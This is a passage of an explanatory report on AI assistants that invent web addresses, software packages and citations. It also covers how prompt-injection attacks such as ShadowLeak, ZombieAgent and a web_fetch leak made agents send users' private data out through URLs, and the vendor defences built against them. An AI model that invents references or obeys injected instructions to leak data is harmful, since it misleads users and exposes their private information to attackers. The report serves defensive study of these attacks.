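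Unit 42 looked for invented domains on a much larger scale. It ran 685,339 prompts about 913 brands through two small models released in April and June 2025. Of the 2.1 million different addresses in the answers, 37% did not lead to a working page. Unit 42 had designed the prompts to make the models invent addresses, so that rate is weak evidence about ordinary use.

Unit 42 reports about 250,000 unregistered domains that a criminal could register, which is hard to reconcile with its own breakdown of the dead addresses. Half were invented pages on real domains and 39.5% were invented subdomains of real domains, and an outsider can register neither. Only 10.8%, or about 87,600 addresses, were on wholly invented domains, which is too few to include 250,000 different domains. Security systems had already flagged another 13,229 addresses as malicious. Unit 42 describes these as invented too,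 although a model could have learned a real malicious address from its training data.

### Invented software packages

The main public registries of software packages are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Anyone with an email address can publish there. Security researchers use "slopsquatting" to mean registering a malicious package under a name that models invent.

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) reports the first large count of invented packages. It appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. The researchers had 16 models produce 576,000 code samples. Some of the prompts were popular questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers ask for help. A model wrote the others from descriptions of widely used packages.

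The models named 2.23 million packages, and 19.7% of them did not exist. The rate was 5.2% for the commercial models, all of them from OpenAI, and 21.7% for open-source models. The models invented 205,474 different names. Installation commands appeared in only 7% of the output and supplied a minority of the names. The researchers also asked each model which packages the code or the task required, as a programmer might after an error message. The percentages are therefore shares of all the packages named, not of code samples that would try to install a nonexistent package.

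The researchers reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each, to see whether the names recurred. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never in 39%. An attacker would want the recurring names, because other programmers are likely to receive them too. But 81% of the invented names were each produced by just one of the 16 models, which limits how many people a typical name could reach. Only 13.4% were within two characters of a real Python package's name, so a registry that looked only for misspelt versions of real names would miss most of them.

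Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the count in April 2026 with the same prompts and five newer models.

| Model | Invented share of packages named | Share of answers with an invented package |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

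The open model DeepSeek V3.2 has a rate close to those of its commercial rivals, so the 21.7% figure for open models no longer describes the best of them. The commercial models had improved little, since GPT-4 Turbo had already achieved 3.59% in the earlier study. Spracklen and colleagues published the prompts in January 2025, so the newer models may also have seen them during training, which would make the new rates misleadingly low. Churilov's figures do not cover the stronger models released since April 2026.

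Small models still invent far more packages. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some of them very small, and found that 24.7% of the Python packages they named did not exist. One of the smallest invented nearly half of the 100,896 packages it named. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) gave five newer models prompts that real users had sent to a chatbot. Their replies used 403 different Python modules, of which 47 were invented. That study counted each module once, so its share is not comparable with the rates above.

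Counts of invented packages depend heavily on how researchers decide that a package does not exist. Churilov's earlier versions gave rates of 4.6% to 6.1%. In November 2026 Churilov checked every name against the live registries, and the rates fell by about a fifth. The largest group of errors came from correct code, because a Python package's name in the registry can differ from its name in the programs that use it.

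All five models that Churilov tested invented the same 104 package names. A criminal who registered one of these could reach users of products from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek at once. Many of the names cannot be registered, however. Churilov had sent a longer, earlier list to the registry PyPI and the security company Socket. PyPI replied that its rules allowed outsiders to register 41 of the names, and Socket found that outsiders could register 12 of the 18 npm names.

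### Remedies for invented packages

Checking each package name against the registry before showing or installing it catches names that nobody has registered. Those names can't do harm yet, but the check approves a name once a criminal has published a package under it. Spracklen and colleagues rejected the method for this reason. They thought a list of known good packages would work better, though someone would have to keep it up to date. *PackMonitor* (2026) proposes monitoring package names as the model writes them. This could prevent a model from naming a package that doesn't exist, but any method that treats registration as proof of a good name would still approve a criminal's registered package.

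Grounding also reduces the rate of invented packages. When Spracklen and colleagues gave two models a few descriptions of real packages relevant to each request, the rate fell from 26.3% to 13.4% for one model, but only from 16.1% to 12.2% for the other. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses* (2026), retrieval cut the average rate for Python from 24.7% to 11.5%. Several methods that change how a model selects its words increased the rate, one of them to 32.3%.

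Further training reduced the rate of invented packages most, to 2.7% for the better of the two models Spracklen and colleagues tried. But that model then solved only 25% of the problems in a standard coding test, down from 51%.

### Who has registered invented names

Researchers registered the two best-known invented package names before any criminal did. Bar Lanyado noticed that models repeatedly told users to install a nonexistent package called "huggingface-cli". According to Willison, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Lanyado published a harmless package under that name and recorded 30,000 downloads in three months. The security company Aikido adds that Alibaba had copied the invented installation command into the instructions for one of its public projects, so some people may have installed the package by following those instructions, without asking a model.

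In January 2026 Charlie Eriksen of Aikido claimed the npm name "react-codeshift", apparently a blend of two real package names. He found, as described in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, that 237 GitHub projects already contained instructions for AI agents to install it. People had copied, adapted and translated the instruction files without checking the name. Downloads began even though the package was empty. An invented name can spread this way without any model repeating the mistake, so giving a model the same prompt again would not measure how far the name had spread.

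Criminals have registered at least a few such names. Churilov checked 2,282 invented names about six months after the models produced them and found 25 registered, or about 1%. One had contained malware, which npm removed, one was a declared reservation, and another was empty. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22.

Churilov had also accidentally published the list of package names that all five models had invented, the day after sending it privately to PyPI and Socket. The list stayed online for about six months. People registered the exposed names no more often than the others, but the groups were so small that the comparison could have detected only a rise in the registration rate from about 1% to more than 10%, so it is weak evidence that publishing such lists is safe.

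At least 23 other names that the models suggested had previously hosted malware. Criminals did not necessarily take these names from a model. People may have made the same mistake first, or the models may have learned the names while the packages still existed. Xygeni's *Slopsquatting Attacks* describes "unused-imports", a malicious npm package whose name models confuse with a real one. It still had about 233 downloads a week in early 2026, but npm had already replaced it with a placeholder under a security hold. The downloads therefore show that people or programs still request the package, not that they still receive malware.

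A package that looks malicious may be a researcher's. According to OpenSourceMalware, people seeking rewards from companies' security programmes accounted for 25% to 41% of the malicious packages added to OSV, a public vulnerability database, between October 2024 and January 2025. Download counts are also ambiguous because they do not record who suggested the package name. The security specialist Seth Larson told The Register that outsiders probably cannot measure how many installations result from invented names unless model providers release more data.

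Unit 42 reports that criminals are exploiting web domains that models invent. It put the invented domains on a watch list and found five that somebody registered 23 to 51 days after its models produced them. At least four then hosted hostile sites. One was a phishing site that imitated a postal service's online marketplace, and another offered a malicious Android app under a postal service's name.

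These registrations were real, but Unit 42 does not show that the criminals got the names from a model, or that a model sent anyone to the sites. Phishers have long combined brands with words like "login" or "app", and models do the same. A few matches could occur by chance with a watch list of some 250,000 names, and Unit 42 gives no comparison with equally plausible names that its models did not produce. In a sixth case, a criminal had registered a domain imitating a bank in the United Arab Emirates 11 months before the models produced it. Unit 42 takes this as evidence that models and criminals arrive at the same names independently, which would mean that criminals have little need to consult a model.

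Companies could register the names that models are likely to invent before anyone else does. Rashid considers this impractical for domains, because models can always produce another variation. That is a strong objection to registering every possible name, but a weaker one when models repeat a name or people have already copied it, as with the one Eriksen claimed. Each domain also costs money every year, and letting one lapse would repeat Salesforce's mistake. Package registries have a better option because they can prohibit a name for everyone, and PyPI already keeps a list of prohibited names. Unit 42 prefers to watch for new registrations, and it detected the fake marketplace on the day someone registered the domain. This allows a quick response but does not prevent the registration.

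### Broken and misleading citations in AI search tools

Assistants that search the web also get addresses wrong. In early 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles by 20 publishers and asked them for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. Pasting any of the excerpts into Google brought up the original among the first three results. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, reports that the tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. The error rate was 37% for Perplexity and 94% for Grok 3.

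In the Tow Center's test, Grok 3 cited addresses that led to error pages in 154 of its 200 answers, and DeepSeek attributed 115 of its 200 excerpts to the wrong source. A link to a real but wrong article is harder to notice than an error page, because the reader has to read the article to find the mistake. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 of its 200 answers, so readers could seldom tell from its wording that an answer might be wrong. The Tow Center ran each query once and notes that its design may not reflect how people normally use these tools.

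No one seems to have repeated the Tow Center's test exactly on 2026 models. The closest study, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026), tested six chatbots in February 2026, including versions of Gemini 3, Grok 4 and GPT-5, on 2,100 questions about the day's BBC news. According to Stanford HAI, many of them answered over 90% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but they did much worse when a question contained a small false assumption. Newer assistants evidently handle news better than the Tow Center's figures suggest, but choosing the right answer from a list is a different task from citing the right page. The 2025 error rates are out of date for current products, and no equivalent figures have replaced them.

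Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) measured dead links more directly in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*. They collected the web addresses that ten models and agents cited in answers to 100 research questions, and requested each one. If an address failed, they searched for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They classed the address as stale if the archive had a copy and as invented if it didn't.

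Between 5% and 18% of the addresses failed, depending on the system, and 3% to 13% were apparently invented. Google's deep research agent, which searches in several steps and then writes a long report, had the highest share of apparently invented addresses, at 13.3%. The share for OpenAI's equivalent was 3.5%, and most of its dead links were to pages that had once existed. For four other OpenAI models, every dead link was apparently invented. Fixing links to stale pages requires a fresher search index, while a model that invents addresses needs to copy them from its search results instead.

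Rao and colleagues describe their rates of invention as cautious lower limits, which is doubtful because the archive is incomplete and a real page missing from it would count as invented. They also tested GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions from experts in 32 fields. About 8% of the 168,021 addresses failed. Medicine was one of the worst fields, with 17.4% of Claude's links dead. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier.

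Few published counts cover citations of real pages that don't support the claim, because someone has to compare each page with the claim. Techdirt's *Tow Center Study Again Shows “AI” Sucks At Conveying Accurate News* reports a related result from a BBC test in early 2025, in which 13% of the AI summaries altered quotations or made them up. A link to the original article would still have worked in those cases.

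These counts don't measure how many readers would have opened the link. Researchers quoted by CJR (2026) found that people who get news from AI seem to prefer its answers to clicking on individual stories, although they know the answers can be wrong. Not clicking protects them from hostile links but also means they rarely discover a bad citation.

### Invented references in published papers

Academic papers show what happens when people pass on references without checking them. A criminal can't register a made-up article title the way they can a web address or package name, so the damage is to scholarship rather than security. But every invented reference in print got past an author, and usually reviewers and editors too.

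Invented references are becoming more common in published papers. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises a study in *The Lancet* of about 2.5 million biomedical papers, in which the share containing a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 by early 2026. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three leading conferences on language technology in 2024 and 2025, half of them from the latest conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 17 invented references in the 2026 proceedings of a major conference on computing education, up from three the year before.

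The *Lancet* study identified 4,046 fabricated references over more than three years. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), which also covers preprints in other fields, puts the number at about 147,000 for 2025 alone. The two studies' collections overlap only in part, and the larger figure is a statistical estimate, while the smaller one counts references that the researchers identified as fabricated.

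Automatic detection can flag real references as invented. An early version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of the references in a set of AI survey papers were suspect. When the references were read again from the papers' source files, the fabrication rate was about 0.14%. The original figure had come from errors in extracting and classifying the references. In *Testing Our Foundations*, a manual check found that only 30 of the 464 flagged references were invented.

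### Checking that a link works

Rao and colleagues built a tool that lets a model test its own links before it finishes an answer. The tool requests each address and checks the Wayback Machine if the page is missing. On 435 questions, the share of links confirmed dead fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also report that 1.8% of the links in GPT-5.1's final answers were probably invented, which is hard to reconcile with only 0.6% being dead.

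The model has to act on what the tool reports. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, kept proposing addresses that the tool had already rejected, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers were still dead. The tool could not classify 10% to 20% of links, often because a site blocked automated visitors or required payment. When the researchers opened a sample of these pages in a real browser, most were available.

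The tool classes a link as live if the server returns a page, and phishing sites return pages too. Every malicious link in Netcraft's 2026 test led to a working site, so the tool would have classed them all as live. It works well against dead references but doesn't protect users once somebody has registered an invented name. If an assistant deleted every dead link, malicious links would make up a slightly larger share of those left.

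Also checking the site's reputation would catch some known phishing pages, but Unit 42 found that criminals could have a hostile site running within hours of registering a new domain. Some hostile sites show a harmless page to automated checkers and the phishing page to human visitors. A good reputation can also mislead, since the fake Wells Fargo page that Perplexity recommended in 2025 was on Google's free website service. An assistant would do better to check a login page's address, like a customer service number, against the few that the company has published.

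## Engineering documents on rendering limits and exact-URL checks

A link can lead to a genuine page and still carry private data in its address. Vendors therefore also restrict what an assistant's reply can display and which addresses the assistant can open by itself. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have described their restrictions publicly, and outside researchers have found gaps in all four.

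### What Gemini and Copilot leave out of a reply

*Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (Google, 2025) describes a markdown sanitiser, a program that finds images with outside addresses in Gemini's replies and does not render them, so the user's browser never requests them. Google concludes that EchoLeak's image leak was "not applicable" to Gemini. That holds as long as the sanitiser recognises every notation for an image, which Microsoft's filter failed to do in EchoLeak.

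Google treats links less strictly. If its Safe Browsing service flags a link as suspicious, Gemini replaces it with the words "suspicious link removed". Other links stay clickable, so Checkmarx could still demonstrate a one-click leak four months after Google published its account.

The security company Tenable examined the same defences from outside. Its researchers write in *The Trifecta* that links in Gemini's replies led first to a google.com address, which would let Google check them when the user clicks. Gemini also cut suspicious replies short and sometimes refused to answer when it detected an injection.

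Because of these limits, the researchers looked for a route that did not depend on the reply, and found one in Gemini's tool for opening web pages. Tenable explains in *Gemini Browsing Tool* that an injected instruction could make the tool request an address containing the user's saved details and location. Gemini did not ask for confirmation, and the limits on images and markdown did not apply because the tool made its own requests. Google has since changed Gemini to prevent the leak. In a later account of its defences, Google wrote that indirect prompt injection is not the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on".

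How much rendering limits inconvenience people depends on what they use the assistant for. An assistant that never loads outside images can't show a hotel's photographs from the hotel's own website, so the user has to open the site. If Gemini removes a genuine link, the user has no way to correct the mistake, because a notice replaces the address.

Displaying the full address would let the user judge it, though many genuine addresses contain long strings of characters that mean nothing to a reader. A developer could also show every address as plain text, which loads nothing automatically and can't be clicked by accident. But users would have to copy each address into a browser, which makes checking citations tedious, and some messaging applications turn plain addresses back into links and preview them.

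Microsoft takes a similar approach in its Copilot products. After Rehberger reported the image leak, the company deterministically blocked that way of sending data out. It later blocked "certain untrusted links" too, but does not explain which ones. Microsoft also writes that it looks for variants of each reported leak. This did not prevent SearchLeak and ReLeak, which both used Bing to relay image requests in 2026.

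Microsoft names two other ways for data to leave that limits on rendering don't affect. One is a tool call, such as writing to a public code repository. The other is a covert channel, which conveys information through something other than the content of a message. For example, an outsider who can observe whether the assistant used a certain tool can learn the answer to a yes-or-no question.

Microsoft also advises customers to limit what Copilot can read. Administrators can label sensitive files and set a policy that stops Copilot from summarising them. This protects the files even when an injection goes undetected, but employees can no longer use Copilot for much of their work with those files.

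### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

OpenAI began checking image addresses in ChatGPT in December 2023 and improved the check as reports came in. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* records one improvement. Tenable reported a weakness on 15 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a fix a week later, and all users had it by the end of the month.

In June 2025 the security company Radware found that OpenAI had left another route open in Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that spends between five and 30 minutes reading web pages and connected accounts before it writes a report. *ShadowLeak* describes a demonstration in which the user had connected a Gmail account and asked for research on the day's emails. An injected instruction in one email led the agent to open a URL containing an employee's name and home address.

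ChatGPT could load images only from a limited set of domains, but Radware saw no comparable restriction on the pages the agent could open. The agent's request came from OpenAI's servers, so the user saw nothing, and the user's employer could not have detected it on its own network.

Trained refusal gave some protection. The agent refused Radware's first attempts, and at one stage it searched the web for the suspicious address instead of opening it. The final version of the attack succeeded in every test, but Radware doesn't report how many tests it ran.

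OpenAI later published recognisably the same email and reported a 50% success rate. Radware had sent OpenAI a more reliable version the day after its first report, so the companies may have tested different versions. Even the lower rate is high for an attack that requires only one email.

OpenAI fixed the leak in early August without telling Radware, and acknowledged it on 3 September. Radware shared its findings on 18 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft*.

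After OpenAI's fix, ChatGPT could open an address only exactly as it had received it and could not add anything to it, even when told to. The rule was based on the assumption that an address written before the conversation cannot reveal anything from the conversation.

Radware's *ZombieAgent* showed that this assumption was wrong, because a choice among permitted addresses can convey information. Radware again emailed a user who had connected an account to ChatGPT and obtained private data without the user clicking anything. It also got around a rule that kept ChatGPT's memory apart from connected accounts, so a leak could continue in later conversations. Radware tried images in the user's browser too, but found them less reliable and easier to block. OpenAI's image check therefore probably made theft harder, though it did not cover the agent's own browsing.

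Radware reported ZombieAgent through Bugcrowd on 26 September 2025. Bugcrowd reproduced the attack within four days, but OpenAI did not fix it until 16 December, 81 days after the report.

According to the news report *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, the new rule stopped ChatGPT from opening a link from an email unless the address was in a well-known public index or the user had supplied it in the chat. This prevented the sender of the email from choosing which address ChatGPT opened, at least among addresses that were not already public.

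Pascal Geenens of Radware calls guardrails of this kind "a quick fix to stop a specific attack". This fits the ban on altering addresses, which one revised email defeated. It fits the later rule less well, because that rule applies to links in any email, whatever its instructions. Radware recommends that companies continuously compare an agent's actions with what the user asked for. The company was testing a product for protecting AI agents at the time, so it had a commercial interest in this advice.

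### OpenAI's exact-URL check

In January 2026 OpenAI described a general form of the rule, which it calls Safe Url. The check has four steps:

1. A crawler, a program that scans public web pages, builds an index of the addresses it finds. It has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data.
2. When ChatGPT is about to load a page or image automatically, OpenAI compares the whole address with the index.
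3. If the address is in the index, ChatGPT loads it without asking the user.
4. If it isn't, OpenAI either tells the agent to try a different website or warns the user before anything opens.

For example, if the crawler has found `https://pictures.example/cats/tabby.png` (a dummy address), ChatGPT can load the picture automatically. If the model adds `?note=hello`, the address no longer matches the index, although the domain and the picture are the same. A domain allowlist containing `pictures.example` would accept both addresses.

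An address that somebody published independently of a conversation is unlikely to contain private data from that conversation. An exact-URL check therefore also protects against several failures of domain allowlists. In the Superhuman and Salesforce leaks, the domain was on the allowlist and the private data was elsewhere in the address. A crawler would not have found an address containing a particular customer's emails or sales leads, so an exact-URL check would have stopped the automatic request.

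OpenAI's post does not explain whether ChatGPT checks every address in a chain of redirects. This may matter little for data theft, because an address that contains no private data gives the server nothing private to forward. But a redirect could still take the agent to a hostile page.

OpenAI claims only that the check prevents the agent from "quietly leaking user-specific data through the URL itself". This does not rule out leaks through requests that the user approves. OpenAI also warns that a page that passes the check may contain misleading content, attempts to manipulate the user or further injected instructions.

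Two months later OpenAI described Safe Url as a way to detect when information from a conversation would reach a third party. The check in the January post does this indirectly, by testing whether an address was already public and treating every other address as a possible leak. A page published an hour ago, or one on a company's internal website, could be missing from the index even though its address contains nothing private. Most of the inconvenience therefore falls on people who use new or private pages.

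Rehberger guessed in 2023 that ChatGPT might be looking up images in Bing's index. He notes on Embrace The Red that OpenAI built its own index instead. He found ways around earlier versions of the check and presented them at a security conference in 2024. He dates the stronger version to about August 2025. But ZombieAgent still worked in late September, so OpenAI evidently had not yet applied the index to links from email.

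Rehberger calls the new check "a significant improvement" but not a complete solution. The agent's choice of which indexed address to open can still leak a little information, and he reports that OpenAI acknowledges this in its technical paper, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*. He suggests that OpenAI could store each response for a few minutes or stop the agent from opening the same address twice in one session. He had not tested whether OpenAI already does either. Both measures would reduce the leak but not end it, and a single yes-or-no answer is enough to reveal some secrets.

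By March 2026, OpenAI applied the check to pages and bookmarks in its web browser, Atlas, and to the searches and page visits that Deep Research makes. Small applications that ChatGPT creates or runs for a user instead run in a sandbox that can detect unexpected communication and ask for the user's consent.

Rehberger worried that some of OpenAI's own developers might not know about the check. He seems to have been right to worry, since OpenAI registered the image flaw in its Codex desktop app in July 2026, six months after publishing the check.

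An outside test had more favourable results for ChatGPT itself. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested whether AI models could be made to reveal confidential information from their context. ChatGPT leaked nothing in 48 valid trials, under conditions in which a model used through its developer interface leaked up to 100% of the time. With so few trials, ChatGPT's true leak rate could still be as high as about 6%. The researchers could not observe ChatGPT's internal workings, so they do not credit any particular safeguard. The exact-URL check may have contributed, as may OpenAI's instructions to the model or safeguards OpenAI has not described.

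### Anthropic's rule for web_fetch

Anthropic's web_fetch tool lets Claude open web pages and PDF documents. It also checks for an exact URL match, but against addresses from approved sources in the conversation instead of a public index.

*Web fetch tool*, Anthropic's documentation for developers, sets out the rule for which addresses Claude can open. Before July 2026, Claude could open an address from the user's messages, from the results of the developer's own tools, or from earlier web searches and fetched pages. It could not open an address it had composed itself, or one produced by a program it had run in Anthropic's sandbox. The tool also rejects addresses longer than 250 characters.

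This approach avoids some of the false alarms that an index causes. Claude can open a page published a minute ago if the user pastes in the address, and Anthropic doesn't need an index of the whole web to check it. The weakness is that outsiders can also put addresses into a conversation by writing them into pages that Claude reads.

When Anthropic launched the tool in September 2025, Willison (2025) wrote that a rule accepting addresses only from the user's own messages would have been an interesting new defence, but that Anthropic's rule "isn't quite that smart".

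Ten months later, the researcher Ayush Paul built a website that got Claude to reveal the user's name, home city and employer, as Willison (2026) describes. Claude drew these details from the memories its ordinary chat keeps of earlier conversations. Claude was allowed to follow links on a page it had already opened, so the hostile site could supply the permitted addresses. Claude conveyed the information through its choice of links, the same method used in ZombieAgent.

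Anthropic then stopped web_fetch from following links in the pages it fetches. It paid Paul no reward, saying it had already found the problem internally. The change makes Claude less useful for research. If an article links to its source, Claude can no longer follow the link and must find the source's address through a search or get it from the user.

Anthropic had warned developers that some risk remained and advised them to use the tool only in trusted environments or with non-sensitive information. Developers who worry about data theft can turn the tool off, allow only certain domains, or limit how many pages Claude can fetch. This last limit reduces how much information a series of choices can convey, but Anthropic sets none by default. These options are for people who build applications with Claude, so ordinary users of Claude's chat, which Paul attacked, depend on what Anthropic has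 chosen.

Glean, whose AI assistant works with companies' internal information, leaves more of the decision to its customers. According to its *Untrusted URL monitoring*, administrators can choose whether to trust links that a tool has returned and how strictly to match them. Matching the full address makes a link untrusted if anything has been added to it, while matching only the domain accepts any link on the same domain as one the tool returned. Glean describes full matching as the strictest option and recommends it to guard against data hidden in added parameters. Domain matching is more convenient when an assistant has to build links to internal records, but it has the same weaknesses as a domain allowlist.

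The table compares the rules that match whole addresses.

| Rule | Addresses it permits | What the user or administrator gives up |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT after ShadowLeak | Any address exactly as received | Pages that require the assistant to edit an address |
| ChatGPT with the index | Addresses in the public index or supplied by the user | Automatic access to many new and private pages |
| Claude's web_fetch before July 2026 | Addresses from the user, the developer's tools, searches and fetched pages | Addresses that Claude composes |
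| Claude's web_fetch since July 2026 | The same sources, except fetched pages | Following links from one page to the next |
| Glean with full matching | Unaltered links from trusted tools | Links that the assistant has adapted |

ZombieAgent and Paul's attack both worked because an outsider could supply the permitted addresses. The later rules make this harder, but each also removes something an assistant could previously do for its user.

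### Warnings and requests for confirmation

When vendors cannot determine by rule whether an action is safe, they often ask the user. Microsoft treats consent as a last resort, for cases it cannot sufficiently detect or prevent by other means. In Outlook, for example, Copilot can draft an email, but the user has to approve the text and send it. Google's Gemini asks for confirmation before certain risky operations. If a user tells Gemini to delete all of Saturday's events, it lists the events it found and waits for an answer.

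These requests work because users can see what they are approving, by reading the draft or comparing the listed events with what they meant to delete. A web address is harder to judge. OpenAI's warning shows the address with a notice that the link is unverified and may share data from the conversation. The user can then copy the link or open it. But the warning appears because the address is missing from an index, so it can't show whether the address contains private data.

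In March 2026 OpenAI described a more informative approval request, which shows the user the information that would be sent. The user can check this information much as they would check a draft, provided they recognise it. Someone who sees their home address in the request has a good reason to stop, even if they trust the website.

OpenAI argues that strict lists of trusted sites cause so many warnings that people learn to click through them. The same could happen with its exact-URL check, especially for people who often use pages that the crawler cannot reach. OpenAI tries to avoid this by approving public addresses automatically and sometimes sending the agent to another website instead of asking the user. Neither of its two posts includes figures on how often users see a warning or how many open the link anyway, which would be the best evidence of whether the warning works.

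The limited experimental evidence gives little reason to rely on warnings alone. In the study by Li, Dai and colleagues, most participants noticed nothing wrong even after an alert interrupted their work. Exceptions can also defeat a confirmation rule, as they did when Copilot Cowork sent messages to its own user without approval.

Google also notifies users after it blocks something. If Gemini finds injected instructions in a file it is summarising, it can remove the reply and display a notice with a link to a help page. Users can't click through the notice to the blocked reply, so this protection doesn't depend on their judgement, but it works only if Gemini detects the attack, which vendors cannot guarantee.

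### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

OpenAI also offers Lockdown Mode, a setting for people who want stronger protection. OpenAI says the setting is meant to "help prevent the final stage of data exfiltration" by limiting the requests that ChatGPT can send to outside servers. OpenAI announced it in February 2026, and Willison later reported that it was rolling out to personal accounts, including free ones, and to business accounts that customers set up themselves.

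Lockdown Mode restricts external communication, one of Willison's three conditions. ChatGPT can still have access to private data and read hostile text, so an injected instruction could distort an answer, for example by making it recommend a fraudulent company, even if ChatGPT could not send anything out.

A separate mode lets OpenAI impose limits that most users would find too restrictive, and people who handle confidential material can accept the loss of features. But it protects only those who know about it and turn it on. Offering it also suggests that OpenAI doesn't consider ChatGPT's ordinary safeguards sufficient for everyone.

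### Tracking where data came from

An exact-URL check depends on where an address came from. Researchers have also designed assistants that track where each piece of data came from and who is allowed to see it. This technique, called information-flow control, is much older than language models.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of the day's email, which includes a confidential contract and a message from a stranger. The system labels the contract as private and the stranger's message as untrusted, and any text derived from either keeps its label. If the assistant then tries to open an outside address containing words from the contract, an ordinary program blocks the request. The program does not interpret the stranger's message, so persuasive wording does not affect the decision. This addresses the fault Aim Labs identified in EchoLeak, where an outsider's email could direct what Copilot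 did with internal files.

Microsoft has developed one such system, FIDES, which it describes as a deterministic way to prevent indirect prompt injection. Microsoft presents FIDES as research that will inform later defences, so it is not evidence that Copilot already works this way.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a design by researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich that also separates planning from reading. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model, which cannot use any tools, extracts the facts the plan needs from emails, web pages and other untrusted material. Separate software runs the plan, records the source of every value and applies security rules before each use of a tool. An instruction hidden in an email can give the second model a false fact, but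 it cannot add a step to the plan.

The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of tasks for AI agents that use tools such as email and banking. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in force, while an undefended system completed 84%. The models in that test date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap may be different with current ones.

Some of the loss comes from CaMeL's design. It writes its plan before anything has read the user's email, so it can't handle a request to read a colleague's email and do whatever it asks. Its rules can also block legitimate steps, and if the system then asks for permission frequently, users could again get into the habit of approving without reading. Somebody also has to write the rules for each tool. An exact-URL check needs much less of this work, which may be why OpenAI and Anthropic adopted one first.

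CaMeL's rules control what the assistant can do with tools and where data can go, but they don't prevent false statements in a summary. An email like the one Figueroa sent to Gemini could still produce a false security warning, and the reader could call the number in it.

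## Controlled tests of whether models write the attacker's link

When no rule blocks a hostile link, the reader's protection depends on the model not writing it. Developers therefore train models to ignore instructions in outside content. Researchers can measure how well this training works by planting an instruction in such content, running a model many times and counting how often it follows the instruction.

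### When a model should repeat a link

Developers can't simply train a model never to write links supplied by outsiders, because users often want those links. A good summary of a conference invitation, for example, includes the organiser's registration link. If the invitation tells recipients to register by Friday, the summary should mention that too, even though it is an instruction from an outsider.

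Users also ask for exact text. A shop owner may want every product description to end with the same link, and a marketing department may want links that record which newsletter a customer came from. Some useful links contain private information, such as the user's home address in a link to directions.

An attacker could ask for any of these. A hostile link and a useful one might be the same kind of text in the same place, so a list of forbidden strings would not tell them apart. The model has to judge whose purpose the link serves, often from the conversation alone.

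That judgement is easier for data theft than for lures. If a stranger's email tells an assistant to put the user's other emails into a web address, the user didn't ask for this and the stranger has no right to the data. A lure may only require the model to copy a link, which models also do in many legitimate summaries. Grok did this for the advertisers on X.

### How developers train models to refuse

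One method, the "instruction hierarchy" that OpenAI researchers described in 2024, ranks the developer's instructions first, the user's next, and text from web pages, files and tools last. Developers train the model on conversations in which these levels conflict, and reinforce the replies that follow the higher level. The model can still use facts from a web page, but it should not let the page change its task.

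Another method fine-tunes the model on examples of injection. Researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, and Meta developed a version called SecAlign, also in 2024. They inserted instructions into documents that came with ordinary tasks. For each task, they paired a reply that did what the user had asked with one that obeyed the inserted instruction, and trained the model to make the first more likely than the second. Meta later released open models trained this way. *The Framing Gap* found that a SecAlign model passed a standard injection test but did not reliably prevent leaks when it worked as an agent with tools.

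Both methods work only if the application labels text correctly. Willison points out that many applications paste outside content into the same message as the user's request. A model trained to follow instructions in the user's messages may then follow the attacker's instructions too.

OpenAI now trains its models against an automated attacker called GPT-Red, which writes injections for the new model to practise on. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on that model's safety tests, the aim is to make the model more resistant while keeping it able to complete legitimate tasks. Unlike a fixed collection of attacks, an automated attacker can keep producing new ones as the model improves. But the model may learn that attacker's habits rather than a general principle. In its tests of jailbreaks, where users try to obtain forbidden help, OpenAI took half the prompts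 from an attacker it had not used in training, though it describes no such split for injections.

### A small model that usually obeyed

In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested a small open model, the seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, with very little protection. In every run, a user asked for a summary of a web page. The application fetched the page and added its title, description and text to the model's input, which also contained a dummy secret. The page contained an instruction to send the secret to the researchers' server. The researchers tried 16 combinations of where the instruction appeared, how the page was reached and how elaborate the instruction was, with 30 runs of each.

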